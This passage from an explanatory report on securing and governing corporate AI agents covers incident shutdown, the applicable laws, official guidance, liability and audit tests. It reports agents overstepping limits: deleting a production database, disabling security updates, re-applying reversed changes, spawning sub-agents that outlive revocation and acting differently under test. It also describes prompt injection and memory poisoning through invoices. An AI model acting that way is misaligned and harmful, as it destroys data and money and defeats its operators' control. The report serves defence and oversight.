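4. **Reverse the changes.** The logs show what the agent changed. Reversing earlier is risky, because an agent that is still running may notice that its change has disappeared and make it again.

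If money has left the company, someone should call the bank immediately instead of waiting for the fourth step, because the chance of recovering the money falls every hour.

Administrators may be tempted to disable the agent's account and leave it at that. Suppose they do this to the invoice agent at 14:00. Several things could still go wrong:

| What may continue | Why | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
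| The current session, until 14:10 | The ERP system accepts the agent's token until it expires | Refusing the token in the ERP system |
| A sub-agent that started at 13:50 | It has its own token, valid for an hour | Revoking that token and ending the sub-agent |
| A job in the cloud | It runs under a different role | Ending the job |
| The payment run at 18:00 | The ERP system already holds the payments the agent released | Removing them from the run |
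| Access with a token from a shared folder | The token belongs to another account | Cancelling that token too |

Sub-agents are easy to overlook because, as the agencies note, an agent can create them in ways its operators don't always see. Another system may also have stored an earlier decision to allow the agent's requests and keep accepting them, so the team has to clear those decisions too. It should then try the old tokens to confirm that every system refuses them. This test would have revealed the token that Cline missed.

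A company should practise all this before it needs to, with a test agent that has a sub-agent and a scheduled job. The exercise also shows whether the accounts department can pay its suppliers by hand for a day. If it can't, whoever is on duty will hesitate to stop the agent. Before restarting the agent, the team has to remove what caused the problem as well as replace the credentials, because an agent that reloads the same poisoned email from its memory may try to make the same payment again.

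## Who is responsible, and what do official rules and guidance require?

After a company stops an agent and calls the bank, it still has to find out who bears the loss and whether the company broke any rules. The answers may depend on law, guidance or contract. Regulators or courts can enforce a law against anyone it covers. Voluntary guidance carries no penalties of its own, though a regulator or customer may ask whether the company followed it. A contract binds only its parties and often determines who pays.

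Most official documents about agents are voluntary. The binding duties come mainly from older laws on accounting and cyber security, which apply because agents work in systems those laws already cover.

### Laws that already apply

| Law | Who it covers | Duties that affect agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Companies that report to the US securities regulator | Assess internal control over financial reporting every year |
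| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure | Manage cyber risk, including access and suppliers, and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours |
| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Limit access to what approved work requires, and report major technology incidents |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 meet security requirements for the product |

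Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, internal control has to give reasonable assurance that a company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. An invoice agent that renews a subscription without authorisation has bypassed that control. The company has to disclose the weakness only if it is material, meaning it could reasonably lead to an error in the accounts large enough to matter to investors. One small renewal wouldn't be material, but letting an agent both change suppliers' bank details and release payments might be. Coding agents can also affect internal control if they change the ERP software that produces the accounts.

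NIS2 is a directive, so it works through each country's own legislation. It requires senior management to approve and oversee the security measures, so a board can't leave decisions about an agent's access entirely to the engineers who set it up. The measures must be "appropriate and proportionate", but the directive doesn't define those terms for agents.

DORA has applied since January 2025 and is stricter about suppliers. A bank that buys an agent from a vendor remains fully responsible for complying with the law. If the agent supports a critical function, the bank's contract with the vendor must include rights to inspect and audit.

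The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the maker. A coding agent that developers install on their laptops is a product under the Act, while one offered purely as a web service usually isn't. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

A small company outside the listed sectors, such as PocketOS, may not fall under any of these laws. Its duties would then come mostly from its contracts and from data protection law.

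### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems largely by their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, monitoring employees' performance and judging whether a person is creditworthy. It doesn't include matching invoices or fixing bugs, even though an agent doing either could cause heavy losses. The same ERP agent could therefore be high-risk in the personnel department but not in accounts payable. A cloud agent could also count as high-risk if it served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

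Companies that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it, among other duties. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

Some parts of the Act do affect ordinary agents. If an agent writes to suppliers' staff, its provider must design it so that the staff know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to companies that build on those models, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. So the Act may regulate the model inside a coding agent much more heavily than the agent itself.

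### What the joint guidance recommends

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026. Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and sorts the risks into five categories:

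| Category | What can go wrong | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An email assistant can write to any inbox |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | An outdated list of allowed commands lets an agent exceed its role |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
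| Structural | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Tools act for the agent outside the monitored system |

One incident can fall into several categories. In the structural example, the overloaded agents start inventing results, which other agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. The agencies also warn that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format for describing tools.

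The recommendations are arranged by stage:

- **Design:** developers should give each agent its own identity, build in points where a person can intervene, and use several layers of protection in case one fails.
- **Development:** developers and vendors should test agents with different tools and degrees of autonomy, try to break them, and allow only approved versions of outside tools.
- **Deployment:** vendors and operators should start with little access and expand it gradually, and agents should stop and ask when they are uncertain.
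- **Operation:** vendors and operators should monitor agents continuously, require a person's approval for high-impact actions, and issue credentials for privileged actions only when the agent needs them.

The agencies want companies to manage all this within their existing security programmes. They also suggest that companies consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since eliminating a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

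A company can readily follow the recommendation to stop an agent from changing its own permissions. The recommendation to have a second agent check the first one's tasks is harder to justify because this check is less reliable, for the same reason as in code review.

### Should companies use agents only for low-risk tasks?

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Few of the uses described so far would qualify. Supplier records include bank details, and a production database may hold every customer's data.

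The best argument for the advice is that nobody can yet measure an agent's security well. The agencies say that evaluation results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. A company that can't tell how often an agent will fail should at least choose tasks where failure does little harm. The agencies recommend putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until testing methods and standards mature.

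But McKinsey's survey found that many large companies are already expanding their use of agents, and the agencies themselves write that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies' guidance recommends that several agents and a person approve "high stakes actions", which would be largely unnecessary if everyone followed the advice on low-risk tasks.

The OCC, which regulates US national banks, has published a framework for its examiners that covers AI in payments and credit decisions (OCC, 2026). It suggests that banks could apply stricter controls as the consequences of failure grow, with less autonomy and more human oversight for the riskiest uses. The OCC also argues that AI can improve fraud detection and help banks defend against cyber threats, so keeping agents away from sensitive work would mean losing some of these benefits.

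Its framework assesses an agent's risk by what the agent could do, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework guides examiners' judgement and doesn't require banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

A US bank therefore has advice from CISA and the NSA to avoid using agents for sensitive tasks, and advice from the OCC on how to control such use. The OCC's approach is more practical for a company that already uses agents, because one job can include both safe and dangerous steps, such as preparing a payment and releasing it. The caution from CISA and the NSA still applies to what an agent can read, because an agent that can't make payments may still leak the supplier file. A company that can't restrict what an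 agent reads, or can't reverse what it does, has good reason to follow the stricter advice.

### NIST's standards are still unfinished

US companies often look to NIST for more specific guidance. Its work on agents is voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury says it may influence procurement, vendor checks and perhaps what regulators expect.

NIST asked the public about agent security in January 2026, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The following month it announced a wider programme, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which supports industry-led standards, encourages open protocols, and funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. The initiative coordinates work on standards but isn't a standard that a company can comply with. The identity project, also unfinished, is part of the same effort.

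The control overlays could be more useful to an auditor. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. An overlay for agents might specify how to apply a general rule about privileged accounts. According to DHInsights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025), the planned single-agent overlay is meant for enterprise copilots and coding assistants.

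NIST has made little visible progress on the agent overlays. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed. The only outline available was from January and covered predictive AI, such as a model that scores credit applications. The October update changed the project's name.

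In November NIST also released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) describes it as a common language for later standards and practice guides. The vocabulary should help vendors and auditors use terms such as "prompt injection" in the same sense, but it doesn't set a standard that systems must meet.

NIST has moved faster on guidance for incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. One is to design security controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

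The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The PocketOS deletion fits this definition well. A payment caused by a hidden instruction in an invoice would not count, because the agencies treat an attacker's instructions as instructions. A company that reports only control incidents would leave out a common kind of attack on agents.

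The joint guidance appeared five months before the document and had two of the same authors. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* overlooks that guidance when it calls the document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents.

NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part on cyber security incidents that involve AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If NIST writes the second part, companies would have official guidance for cases where an agent causes harm without a break-in.

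### What OWASP's list adds

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Giskard (2025), an AI testing company, gives the ten names. The examples below apply them to the systems in the earlier sections:

| Risk | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A false invoice makes the agent pay an attacker |
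| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its payment tool to pay the same bill twice |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent opens payroll with a manager's login |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to an MCP server starts copying emails |
| Unexpected code execution | Text in a bug report ends up running as a command |
| Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants a false payment rule that the agent remembers |
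| Insecure inter-agent communication | An outsider forges a message from the orchestrator |
| Cascading failures | Several agents rely on one agent's wrong exchange rate |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A manager approves a payment because the agent's explanation is convincing |
| Rogue agents | An agent keeps pursuing a goal that its owner never approved |

The list is most useful for finding gaps in a company's own risk assessment. For example, a team may have thought carefully about prompt injection but forgotten that its agents keep memories between jobs. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which Aikido explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This goes beyond least privilege. Two agents may have the same permission to change a server, but one has less agency if it must propose each change first.

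OWASP links its risks to real events, though not always precisely. For example, OWASP (2025) cites Amazon Q as a case in which agents used legitimate tools destructively, but the malicious code never ran. The case instead shows how an attacker got harmful instructions into a product.

### Who answers for an agent's actions?

Four parties usually influence what an agent does. In the PocketOS dispute they were four separate companies:

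| Party | PocketOS dispute | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | How the model behaves, and what the developer discloses about its weaknesses |
| Agent vendor | Cursor | The agent's tools, its sandbox and when it must ask for approval |
| Platform provider | Railway | What a token allows, and whether a deletion can be undone |
| Deploying organisation | PocketOS | Which agent it uses, where it keeps its credentials and backups |

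A sensible starting point is to hold each party responsible for the failures it was best placed to prevent. Anthropic can make the model's bad guesses rarer but can't promise to eliminate them. Cursor could have forced the agent to stop, and PocketOS could have kept a recent backup elsewhere.

Railway probably had the best chance of preventing the immediate loss, because it could protect every customer with one change and already knew that API deletions had no delay. This is a judgement about prevention, and a court might divide the loss differently.

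The joint guidance doesn't settle such disputes. It addresses developers, vendors and operators of agents, so it doesn't cover Railway's role, which was only to provide the interface that accepted the call from Cursor's agent. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but an internal policy can't make another company pay.

PocketOS would still have to answer to its own customers, the car rental firms that bought its software and had no reason to know which coding agent it used. PocketOS could try to recover its losses from its suppliers, but how much it recovered would depend largely on the suppliers' terms.

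Standard terms for business software commonly limit what the supplier has to pay, often to the fees for the past year. Suppose a customer pays 200 a month for a coding agent, and the agent causes a loss of 60,000. With a limit of twelve months' fees, the most the customer could recover is:

12 × 200 = 2,400

The customer would bear the other 57,600 even if the vendor admitted its product was at fault. Some terms assign the risk more directly, such as SAP's, which let customers run their own MCP servers at their own risk.

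In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. A company may therefore have to pay for a subscription that its agent renewed, even though nobody asked for the renewal. The supplier can't easily see the agent's internal limits, so the company is in a better position to prevent the mistake.

Before connecting an agent to important systems, a company should check whether its contracts treat every action taken under its credentials as the company's own. It should also check whether the vendor must hand over logs after an incident, help restore data and give notice before changing the model. A small customer may be unable to negotiate these terms and may have to give the agent less access instead.

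### What could an auditor check today?

An auditor can't establish that an agent is safe, but can test many of the controls around it:

| Control | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent is registered | Compare the register with the accounts that are active | Agents that use employees' logins |
| No agent combines forbidden permissions | Add up the permissions of all agents under one orchestrator | Stray credentials |
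| A person approves large payments | Match each payment with an earlier approval for the same amount and account | Whether the person read the details |
| The company can cut off an agent | Revoke a test agent's token and try to use it | Tokens that nobody knows about |
| Agents can't alter the log | Try to change an entry with an agent's credential | Whether the log is complete |

Auditors often check a sample, which can miss a control that fails only occasionally. Suppose 5% of large payments skip the required approval. The chance that none of them appears in a random sample of 25 is:

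0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

With a sample of 60, the chance falls to about 5%. Agents leave digital records, so the auditor could instead compare every payment with the approval log. This would find every missing approval if both records were complete.

Much of the joint guidance is hard to test this way. The agencies ask for "robust" input validation, regular reviews and the minimum permissions for a task, but don't say how many attacks the validation must stop or how often to hold a review. They don't define "low-risk" either, so two auditors could examine the same invoice agent and disagree about whether the company should be using it. The October practices have a similar gap, because they advise organisations to score the severity of incidents but list severity scores among the areas for future work.

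A company can fill some of these gaps with its own limits. It might require that every active agent appear in the register within 24 hours and that all systems refuse a revoked token within ten minutes. An auditor could test both, though the company would have to justify the numbers.

Tests of the model need repeating more often than tests of limits enforced outside it. If an auditor tests the invoice agent in March and the vendor replaces its model in June, the March result is weak evidence of how the agent behaves for the rest of the year. A payment limit in the ERP system works the same way with either model, so the auditor can rely on an earlier test of the limit as long as nobody has changed it or found a way around it.
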